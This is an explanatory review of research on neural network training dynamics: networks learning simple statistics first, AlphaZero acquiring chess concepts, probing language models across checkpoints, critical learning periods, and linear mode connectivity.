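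One task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier with the same amount of information about the labels would have explained 31%. The explained part stayed roughly level as the network kept improving, even after it had fitted every training image, so further training added to what the linear classifier had captured without erasing it.

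Nakkiran and colleagues then trained an 18-layer network and replaced the linear classifier with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each explained nearly all of the large network's performance for a time and then levelled off, though the stages were less distinct with four and six layers. The six-layer network explained 72%, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. They caution that the large network may not be linear early in training. A linear classifier agrees with most of its predictions, but the large network's boundary between the classes may still be complicated.

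Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, shifted the focus from the network's function to its data. The simplest statistic of a class is its mean, the average image. The covariance comes next and describes how each pair of pixels varies together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at a time.

They first analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. Early in training, its weights point along m, the difference between the two class means. They then turn towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features both differ by 1 between the classes, but the variance within each class is 4 for one feature and 1 for the other. The early solution weights the features equally, while the later one gives the noisier feature a quarter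 of the other's weight. Fourth-order statistics later turn the line further, towards perfect separation. The boundary stays straight throughout, so the neuron uses increasingly complex statistics without computing a more complex kind of function. This is a different kind of simplicity from the one Nakkiran and colleagues measured.

The same calculation does not extend even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues turned to experiments with imitations of CIFAR-10, which they call clones. For the simplest of the three clones below, they measured the mean and covariance of each class and drew random images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. These images have no higher-order structure. The other clones came from image generators and looked more realistic. The team trained copies of ResNet18 from identical starting weights, one on the photographs and one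 on each clone, and tested all of them on real photographs.

| Training images | What they share with CIFAR-10 | Steps for which accuracy matches training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | Also some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

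Fifty steps of 128 images each cover about an eighth of the training set. During those steps, the higher-order structure of real photographs did not improve the network's accuracy.

The lower rows of the table are less precise. A distribution can have a mean and covariance with no higher-order statistics, but no distribution has statistics only up to the third order or any later one, so Refinetti and colleagues could not add one order at a time. The figures of 1,000 and 2,000 steps show that more realistic images stay useful for longer, but not which order of statistics the network was using.

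The pattern also appeared in a small two-layer network, in other convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, which handles an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a ResNet18 that started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, instead of from random weights. This matters because random weights might by themselves favour means and covariances at the start, since sums over many of them are close to Gaussian.

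### Testing normal networks on altered images

An ordinary network could in principle reach the same accuracy as one trained on a clone while relying on something else in the images. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, therefore reversed the design, training networks on real images and testing the checkpoints on altered ones. If a network relies only on low-order statistics, it should classify a dog picture as a goldfish when the picture is given the low-order statistics of goldfish pictures. Removing all higher-order structure from the images should not reduce its accuracy.

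The goldfish test changed the images as little as possible. One edit adjusted the values of each pixel to follow the distribution of the target class, which left a dog recognisable as a dog. A second edit matched the target class's means and covariances. On CIFAR-10, the pixel edit had its greatest effect after about 500 training steps. The effect of the second edit peaked at about 1,000 steps in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which then assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class. Random guessing would assign 10% to that class, and a network unaffected by the edit should assign far fewer, because it would still choose the original class.

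To test the effect of removing structure, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched chosen statistics of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on images that matched only the statistics of individual pixels peaked earlier, and at a lower level, than accuracy on images that also matched the covariance between pixels. On some datasets, early checkpoints classified images whose pixels were drawn independently more accurately than real images.

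Later in training, accuracy on the artificial images fell, often below chance. It fell very little on MNIST, where random images with the right means and covariances still look like digits. Network size made little difference. The main experiments used a version of Adam, but Belrose and colleagues also trained one architecture with SGD to check that the results did not depend on the optimiser.

### The order of layers in language models

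Raghu and colleagues also saw lower layers settle first in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, describe that network as a five-layer language model. They trained their own two-layer recurrent model for 50 epochs on 227 million words of Wikipedia. Its lower layer settled slightly after the upper one.

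They suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. They first measured their model at the end of its first epoch, when it had already trained on a great deal of text, so they could have missed an earlier bottom-up stage. Any order between layers is also hard to detect with only two layers.

In their study, two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights reached a similarity score of only about 0.64, where the theoretical maximum is 1. A score of 0.6 between a language model and some other network is therefore close to the most one could expect.

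Saphra and Lopez also tracked what the layers encoded. They trained separate networks to predict a property of the next word, and compared these with the language model after every epoch. The recurrent layers were most similar to the network that predicted parts of speech, and became so early. They were least similar to the network that predicted topic (which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from), and this similarity took longest to settle. Early on, it was even lower than the similarity to a network trained on shuffled topic labels. Probe results stayed nearly flat over the same period, although the language model was clearly changing, which supports using similarity measures despite their faults.

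Li and co-authors measured effective rank in Pythia and OLMo-2, including at intermediate layers, but effective rank does not show how close a layer is to its final form, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the bottom-up order. Repeating the vision measurement on a transformer would mean comparing each layer with the same layer at the end of training, and with the same layer under another seed to find the ceiling on similarity. In experiments by Raghu and colleagues, the shortcut connections in residual networks raised the similarity between different layers. Transformers have similar connections, which could have the same effect and make any order among the layers harder to see.

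### From single tokens to longer sequences

Means and covariances have an exact counterpart in text, the frequencies of n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Belrose and colleagues represent each position in a text by a list with one entry for each possible token. The entry for the token at that position is 1, and the rest are 0. The average of the entry for "cat" is then the frequency of "cat", so the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) are means. The average product of the entry for "the" at one position and the entry for "cat" at the next is the frequency of "the cat", so the frequencies of neighbouring pairs (bigrams) are second-order statistics, like those used to calculate a covariance. The frequencies of longer n-grams are higher-order statistics.

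This allowed them to repeat the test on language models with artificial text. They generated unigram text, in which each token was drawn at random according to its overall frequency, and bigram text, in which each token depended only on the one before it. They then measured the loss of Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on both kinds of text at checkpoints throughout training. The loss reached its lowest point on unigram text first and then on bigram text, both between about 64 and 256 steps into a run of roughly 143,000. It then rose until about step 1,000, as it had for the image classifiers on artificial images. Different seeds produced almost the same curves.

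After that, the language models' loss on the artificial texts fell again, unlike that of the image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to predict later tokens better. After training step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss on bigram text began to fall over the course of a passage, apparently because the model had become able to pick up the text's statistics as it went along. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and in smaller models the loss rose again late in training.

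*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used real sentences instead of artificial text. It compared the probability that a model gave each of about 78,000 words in context with the probability calculated from n-gram counts in the model's training data, for n from 1 to 5. The 1,418 saved models included Pythia, versions of GPT-2, and two architectures that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. In every family, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, and the correlations with longer n-grams then peaked in order of length. The predictions of larger models later moved further away from those of the short n-grams.

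In one part of their study, Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities from any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher, so the order in which models learn does not depend on attention.

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) samples text "clones" from simplified models of language that include interactions among only a limited number of tokens. Using these clones, it finds that transformers learn interactions among few tokens before interactions among many. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, cites work by Chang and Bergen that identified a part of the network responsible for bigram predictions and found that it forms early in training.

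The finding that networks learn simple statistics first has transferred to language models much better than the finding that lower layers learn first. Belrose and colleagues made closely matching measurements on images and text, and the order of statistics held in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Results from the two recurrent models conflict on the order of layers. The evidence on statistics only covers n-grams of up to five tokens, however, and most of what a large language model can do depends on longer contexts.

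It is less clear why networks learn simple statistics first. *Position* suggests that they may favour frequent patterns, which in natural data happen to be simple. Frequency and simplicity are hard to separate in text, because a pair of tokens occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it. A preference for frequent patterns would also fit the order in which deep linear networks learn broad and narrow distinctions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the strongest evidence on how data shape a model would come from deliberately changing the training data, which is expensive and therefore rare at realistic scale. To separate frequency from simplicity, one could make certain long sequences common while keeping their individual tokens rare everywhere else, and see which the model learns first.

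## AlphaZero: when chess concepts appear inside the network

People describe a chess position or a sentence with concepts such as "king safety" or "noun", rather than with the means, covariances and n-gram frequencies that describe a network's training data. A network may come to represent these concepts at quite different times. They are convenient to study in chess because players have named them over centuries and programmers have turned many into exact formulas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tracked such concepts through the training of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

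AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, which gives better move probabilities than the network's first guess. AlphaZero uses this search to play against itself, and the network learns to predict both the search's move probabilities and the final result. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, training lasted a million steps, each using 4,096 positions drawn from the latest million positions in the self-play games. Every 1,000 steps, an updated copy of the network took over the self-play. The researchers examined the network alone, without the search.

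### Reading one concept from one layer

A concept in this study is a function that assigns a number to a position. McGrath and colleagues used the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, as concepts and wrote another 116 themselves. Some concepts have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others are quantities, such as how freely a player's pieces can move.

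Material balance is a simple example. Players usually count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so someone with an extra rook and one pawn fewer is ahead by 4. To find out how well the tenth layer of one checkpoint represents a quantity like this, the researchers would:

1. take 100,000 different positions from a database of human games and calculate the balance in each;
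2. run these positions through the checkpoint and record the tenth layer's activations;
3. fit a probe, here a weighted sum of the activations that comes as close as possible to the balance, with a penalty on the size of the probe's weights that pushes most of them to zero;
4. test the probe on 30,000 new positions.

The test score is

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

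A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint. Plotting the scores by layer and training step shows where and when the network represents each concept.

For many concepts, the scores stayed low in every layer until around step 32,000. After that, they rose steeply with depth up to about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks, then levelled off. The scores show where in the network a concept can be read, but they don't track when each layer stops changing, so they don't test whether earlier layers settle first, as was found in image classifiers.

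A few concepts behaved differently. The probe for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move kept improving through the later layers, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that the network looks one move ahead. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network as AlphaZero improved, then harder. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may have replaced Stockfish's formula with a better one, or its later layers may have dropped information they no longer needed, so this decline does not necessarily mean that the network forgot anything.

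### Piece values and the order of concepts

To find out which concepts matter to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce the network's predicted result, v, from the concepts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where the c's are the concept values, the w's are fitted weights and b is a constant. The tanh function keeps the answer between −1, a loss, and 1, a win. When the c's are the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece values implied by the network's predictions. These moved towards the customary values, and were close to them after 128,000 steps.

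In the same calculation with six broader Stockfish concepts, material and space (control of territory) were the first to have weights distinguishable from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards. Imbalance, which concerns the combination of pieces on each side, briefly had a small weight at 32,000 steps, which then fell back to about zero.

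Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, found a similar order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 of a single run, before he saw the other results. He found that the earliest version misjudged material in complex positions, and it lost all 100 games against the next. The version from step 64,000 differed from the one at 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety, and the last version was better at telling which attacks would succeed.

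### Openings, and differences between runs

The network's choice of opening moves changed soon after it learned the value of material. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them nearly equal probabilities. After about 25,000 training steps, two of the most popular human choices, moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, quickly became more likely. The combined probability of Black's four classical replies to the king's pawn move rose from 20% to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues compare this rapid change to the sudden changes reported in language models.

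Human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. Entropy, which measures how widely choices are spread, fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86 for AlphaZero's first move, equivalent to going from 20 equally likely moves to about seven. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits for the period 1400 to 1800 to 1.87 bits for top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the human records mostly come from strong players, while AlphaZero's record includes its weak play early in training.

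Separate training runs also ended up favoring different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, many experts consider it equally good for Black's third move to bring out the king's knight or advance the pawn on the queen's-side edge. Of the four runs McGrath and colleagues examined, two gave the knight move about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move between 86% and 89%. A single run would have suggested that AlphaZero had found one move clearly better.

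### What a readable concept establishes

The input already contains every fact about the chess position, so the network's layers can only make those facts easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore interpret a rise in r² as more information becoming accessible to a probe limited to weighted sums.

Their plots include two controls. Layer zero shows how well a probe does on the raw input, and step zero shows how well it does on a network with random weights. A third control, with random labels, scored zero everywhere, so the probes were not succeeding by memorising. The researchers also repeated the measurements on a second training run with a different seed.

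Material shows why the input control is necessary. The input marks the squares that each kind of piece occupies, so a plain piece count is a weighted sum of the input, and a probe could read it before any training. The network does have to learn how much each piece matters, which the fitted piece values measure better than a probe does.

A concept that probes can read may also play no part in the network's decisions. Probes could read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one before the outputs, and imbalance had almost no weight in the prediction of v. Even a large weight would show only a correlation. A player with more material often has more mobile pieces too, so the weight on one concept can partly reflect the effect of the other. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't establish causes. To do that, researchers would have to alter the activations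 that represent a concept and see whether the network's moves change.

Researchers can also look for concepts directly in an agent's play. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studies the concepts of an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. One of these concepts is the bridge, a pair of stones with two possible links between them. If the opponent blocks one link, the player should take the other, so researchers can check whether the agent makes that move.

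Probes also detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. When McGrath and colleagues broke AlphaZero's activations into components without using any chess concepts, most components in the later layers remained unexplained.

### Probing language models during training

Researchers had already probed language models at successive checkpoints. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words, and tested about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. One of their five sets of tests used linear probes for properties such as part of speech. The other four tested the model's own predictions, such as whether it scored a grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one.

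The linear probes made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and on many reasoning tests it learned little. On a test of whether statements hold always, sometimes or never, the untrained model had the best score. Liu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia, news or stories alone. Linguistic knowledge still came first, so the order is fairly robust. The timing depends on what the text contains, and the model learned facts very slowly from stories.

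A pilot experiment in the same study showed that the results depend heavily on the type of probe. Even on an untrained RoBERTa, small neural networks used as probes scored far better than linear probes, and sometimes almost as well as they did at any point in training. They would therefore have revealed little of what the model learned during training.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) came closer to the AlphaZero study. They trained linear probes for nine language tasks on 290 checkpoints of BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, from training runs with five random seeds and up to two million steps. Each probe learned a weighted combination of all the layers. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and slowly after that. Scores for parts of speech and topic were near their final values by step 10,000, and those for grammatical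 relations between words by about step 100,000. The later gains came largely from open-ended categories such as the names of people and organisations, which a model keeps encountering in new text.

Untrained models already scored above 60% on two of the tasks, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues added a second measure, codelength, which is the number of bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels it fails to predict. Codelength shrinks when the model represents a property more consistently. For parts of speech, it kept shrinking after the score had levelled off.

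They also compared the directions the probes read. An angle of 0° means two sets of directions coincide, and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angle between successive checkpoints was about 45° during the steep phase and still 5° to 20° at the end. The directions can therefore keep changing after the score levels off, and a probe trained on one checkpoint may not work on a later one.

The angle between seeds was always above 80°, although scores and the depth at which probes found the information were similar. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the starting weights affect representations more than small differences in data do. However, part of that angle may only reflect a different order of neurons. The difference between AlphaZero runs on the Ruy Lopez is more substantial, because the runs recommend different moves.

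The steep early rise is less certain in larger models that predict the next word. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested several, but the scores had already levelled off by the earliest available checkpoint.

### Following features without choosing them in advance

A crosscoder lets researchers follow features without naming them beforehand. This type of sparse dictionary rebuilds each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. As *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains, a crosscoder takes the activations of several models on the same input and encodes them into one shared list of features. Each model has its own directions for turning these features back into activations. Training pushes a feature's direction towards zero length in any model that doesn't use it, so researchers can compare lengths across checkpoints to estimate when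 a feature appears or fades.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this method to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints, including one triplet from 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens into training. For each feature, the study estimates how the feature's effect on the model's output is divided among the checkpoints. A feature that responds to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it affected the output most at the earliest checkpoint. A probe for a grammatical category could miss this change, because its score might stay level while other features replaced this one.

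The crosscoder's reconstruction loses some information. Replacing the real activations with it raised the model's loss by less than 0.2 in most cases, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. A rise of 0.2 means the typical probability given to the correct token falls by about 18%. Three checkpoints are also too few to show whether a feature appeared suddenly or gradually.

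### Self-play and fixed text

The curves for AlphaZero and BERT have a similar shape, with little progress at first, then a short, steep rise, then a long period of refinement. AlphaZero's rise came about 3% of the way through training, and BERT's ended by 0.5%. These percentages mean little by themselves, because McGrath and colleagues chose the length of AlphaZero's training arbitrarily and the two systems learn from different amounts of data per step.

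The rise may also have different causes in BERT and AlphaZero. BERT trains on a fixed collection of text, but AlphaZero's games change as it improves. When the network doesn't yet value its queen, losing the queen often goes unpunished, and the games contain little evidence about king safety or long-term attacks. Once it values material, so does its opponent, a recent copy of itself, and the network can learn something new from the next games. The order in which AlphaZero learns concepts could therefore depend on when its games began to reward them, as well as on how hard they are to learn. Training a new network on a fixed collection of games from the finished AlphaZero would help to separate these two explanations.

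Self-play also makes the human concepts in AlphaZero more surprising than those in BERT. BERT learned from text written by people who distinguish nouns from verbs, whereas AlphaZero arrived at something close to the customary piece values from the rules and its own games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also finds features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, which probes for established chess concepts are not designed to find.

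## Early training of image classifiers: critical periods and the fixing of the outcome

A few dozen epochs of poor images at the start of training can leave an image classifier worse, however long it trains on better images afterwards. AlphaZero, by contrast, becomes a very strong player even though its first training games are full of blunders. The lasting harm to classifiers resembles a finding in kittens, where covering one eye early in life permanently damages sight in that eye. Biologists use the term "critical period" for a stage of early development when a temporary defect causes lasting harm, and researchers use the same term for neural networks.

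Early training also influences which solution a network reaches. Many different settings of the weights solve a task equally well, and chance events, such as the order of the images, affect which one a run ends in. Several groups have tried to find the point in training after which such events no longer affect the outcome.

### Blurred images and lasting damage

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a cataract by shrinking CIFAR-10 photographs from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. They trained convolutional networks on these blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on the sharp originals for 160 more. A control network trained on the sharp images for the same number of epochs, but never on blurred ones. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher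 than the control's, up to three times as high.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, midway through the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

The shrinking learning rate does not seem to fully explain these results, because the harm also appeared when Achille and colleagues kept the rate constant, though over a longer time scale. In the original runs, the rate shrank by 3% every epoch, to about a twentieth of its starting value after 100 epochs, so a network first trained on sharp images at that point may have been taking steps too small to adapt. The harm also appeared with Adam, in a residual network, and in a network without convolutions trained on handwritten digits, and it was greater in deeper networks.

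Not every defect had this effect. Networks that began with upside-down images, or with class labels swapped at random, recovered quickly once the defect ended. Networks that began with random noise in place of images did worse than the control but better than those that began with blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about real images from noise, but learns from blur that images have no fine structure.

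The filters in the first layer, which are small grids of weights, support this explanation. Networks trained on blurred images developed only smooth filters, and if the blur ended after the critical period, they never acquired the control network's finely patterned ones. Upside-down photographs have as much fine detail as upright ones, so a network trained on them can keep using most of its early features.

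### Fisher information in the weights

To see what changes inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which describes how strongly the network's output probabilities react to small changes in the weights. The full measure is a matrix too large to compute, so they used its trace, the sum along the diagonal:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖².

Here x is an image, y is a label sampled from the network's predicted probabilities, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If the trace is low, small changes to the weights barely affect the predictions.

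The trace rose steeply while accuracy was improving quickly, then fell once the improvement slowed. The harm done by a temporary blur followed a similar curve, even though the researchers computed the trace in a network trained without blurred images. They interpret the rise as the network forming strong connections and the fall as the network removing redundant ones, after which it can no longer reorganise itself.

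Measurements of individual layers fit this interpretation. In a normal run, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers. When the network trained on blurred images, it moved to the higher layers. If the blur ended early, some of it moved back to the middle layers, but if the blur ended late, the distribution hardly changed. Training on upside-down images did not change the distribution.

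The match between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because Achille and colleagues fitted one to the other using an exponential function with three adjustable constants. A simpler possible cause of the fall in the trace is that the classifier became more confident. In a two-class classifier with one weight, the Fisher information for an input x is x²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the first class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the trace can fall 25-fold without any connection disappearing.

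### Competition between pathways

Critical periods also occur in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies a network with two separate pathways of linear layers that receive the same input, like two eyes looking at one scene, and whose outputs are added together. As in the linear networks that Saxe and co-authors solved, the data consist of independent patterns, each with a strength s. If the pathways have learned strengths a and b of a pattern, the remaining error is s − a − b, and both pathways learn from this error.

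For a pathway with D layers whose weights are all equal, their equations reduce to

τ da/dt = D·a^(2 − 2/D)·(s − a − b),

and the same with a and b exchanged. Suppose that s is 1, both pathways start at 0.001, and an experimenter freezes the second until the first has reached 0.01. With two layers per pathway, both then grow in proportion, so the first keeps its tenfold lead and ends up with 91% of the pattern. With four layers, the lead widens as they grow, and the first ends up with 99.8%. Once the two together account for the whole pattern, no error remains for the slower pathway to learn from, however long training continues.

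Simulations matched the equations. In a network with four layers per pathway, freezing one pathway for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every pattern. Freezing it in the middle of training affected only the patterns the network had not yet learned, and freezing it from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference. Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced a 1972 animal experiment in which damage to part of the uncovered eye allowed the covered eye to take over that part's work. They froze one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently prevented the other from learning one pattern. The frozen pathway later learned that pattern and no others.

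A critical period does not require a changing learning rate or non-linear units that get stuck, since these networks have neither. In the two-pathway model, though, the total a + b still reaches s after an early defect. Unlike blur in a classifier, the defect changes how much each pathway contributes without raising the network's final error.

Kleinman and colleagues therefore added a second set-up in which a linear network fills in a table's missing entries from the visible ones. A network that starts from very small weights tends to find a simple table that fills the gaps well, but one that has first trained on a different table may keep features that fit the new table's visible entries and fill its gaps badly. The harm depended on how the two tables were related and how long the network trained on the first, and it grew with the network's depth. This set-up is closer to what happens with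 blur, where coarse features learned early can fit the sharp training images well enough that little error remains to drive the learning of fine features.

### Finding the end of the critical period during a run

Achille and colleagues could locate the critical period only by training many networks to the end. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, propose a test that can locate it within a single run. They define the end of the period as the epoch after which compute-intensive additions to training, such as several randomly altered copies of every image, bring little further benefit.

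Their test treats all the weights as one long list and compares the current list θᵢ with the starting list θ₀ by the cosine distance

1 − (θ₀·θᵢ) / (‖θ₀‖ ‖θᵢ‖).

The distance is 0 if the list points in its original direction and 1 if it has turned 90°. They plot the distance against the epoch, divide each axis by its maximum value, and fit a straight line to each stretch of five epochs. The period ends when the angle of this line falls to 45°, the slope at which the distance would rise from 0 to its maximum over one full training run.

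The baseline networks trained for 200 epochs with three altered copies of each image. Fukase and colleagues dropped the extra copies, or part of the data, once the critical period ended, which cut training time by up to about 60% with little loss of accuracy. The 45° threshold came from their initial experiments and has no theoretical basis. The method finds when extra data stop helping, which may not be when blur stops doing harm.

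### Copies that share a beginning

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how long chance affects the outcome of a run. Their procedure was to:

1. train a network for k steps;
2. make two copies and train both to the end, each with its own random order of images and its own random alterations to them;
3. mix the final weights W₁ and W₂ in 30 proportions, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ with α from 0 to 1, and measure the error of each mixture.

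The mixtures lie on a straight line between the two trained networks. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two networks. For example, if the networks have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst mixture has 50%, the barrier is 41.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 points as no barrier. Two networks without a barrier have linear mode connectivity, meaning that averaging them in any proportion does not raise the error.

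With k = 0, the copies started from identical weights and differed only in the random choices made during training. Some mixtures still did no better than random guessing, except in a small network for handwritten digits, where the error rose by less than a percentage point. As k increased, the barrier shrank and then vanished. The table shows when the barrier vanished for test images, and includes results for pruned networks, which keep only some of their weights.

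| Network | Images | Barrier vanishes at | Share of training | Barrier vanishes after pruning at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | Step 500 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | Step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | Epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | Epoch 6 |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same trend. Frankle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving every pair of copies a full training run with the learning rate reset, and the barriers were practically the same. The ImageNet figures depend partly on whether the barrier is measured on test or training images. On the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 vanished at a later k, and the one for Inception-v3 did not vanish at any k they tried.

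At 128 images per step, 2,000 steps are about five epochs, well before epoch 30, when blur did the most harm in the experiments by Achille and colleagues. The times are not strictly comparable because the networks and learning rates differ, and the two experiments also involve different disturbances. By step 2,000, changing the order of the same images no longer leads ResNet-20 to a disconnected solution, but a new kind of image could still have an effect.

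### Rewinding pruned networks

Frankle and colleagues used the barrier to explain a puzzle about pruning. Engineers can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but a network this sparse from the start usually trains badly. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could be trained alone to full accuracy. To find one, they trained the whole network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again.

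Pruning a network and retraining the surviving weights from their initial values worked on small networks but not on larger ones under standard settings. When VGG-16 kept 1.5% of its weights and restarted from their initial values, it reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the full network. Frankle and colleagues then tried rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at step k instead of their initial values. All four networks in the table recovered full accuracy when step k was early in training.

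The pruned networks reached full accuracy at almost the same k at which the barrier between their copies vanished. For ResNet-20, the two points coincided at all sparsities from about 51% to 13% of the weights remaining. Lowering the learning rate, or increasing it gradually at the start, made both happen at k = 0. Networks pruned at random to these sparsities generally neither reached full accuracy nor lost the barrier. This is strong evidence of a connection, but it does not show that the missing barrier causes the better accuracy. Researchers who use rewinding still need to train the full network first to find out which weights to keep.

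### Changing a single weight

Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of a network with different random choices at every step after they separated, so the experiment cannot show how much one small disturbance matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same images in the same order and removed every other source of randomness. They changed one copy's weights once, by a controlled amount, and compared the two copies at the end of training.

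Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier. A slower increase in the learning rate at the start, larger batches, and wider, shallower networks all made training less sensitive to these changes, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. None of the settings they tried removed the sensitivity at the start.

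The outcome therefore becomes fixed gradually. The network's tolerance of disturbances grows throughout training, and Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 can tolerate the noise of ordinary training from about 3% of the way through. Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the separated copies were the same network with its neurons in a different order. Matching up the neurons did not lower the loss barriers between the copies, and their representations also differed, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

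### Curvature and the learning rate

Curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, limits how large a step gradient descent can safely take. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. A rate of 0.11 gives −1.2, so they end up farther away after each step. The limit is c = 2/η, and *Self-Stabilization* (2022) quotes the classical theorem that the loss must fall as long as the curvature stays below it. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the greatest curvature in any direction, which they call sharpness, climbs during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. The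 loss then jumps up and down from step to step but still falls in the long run. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness climbed from about 200 to about 300. They do not know why it climbs. The finding applies to gradient descent on the whole training set. Under SGD, sharpness does not level off at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still affect it. With the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, sharpness also drops at the end of training because the predictions become confident, which is another reason not to assume that a fall in Fisher information means connections have been removed.

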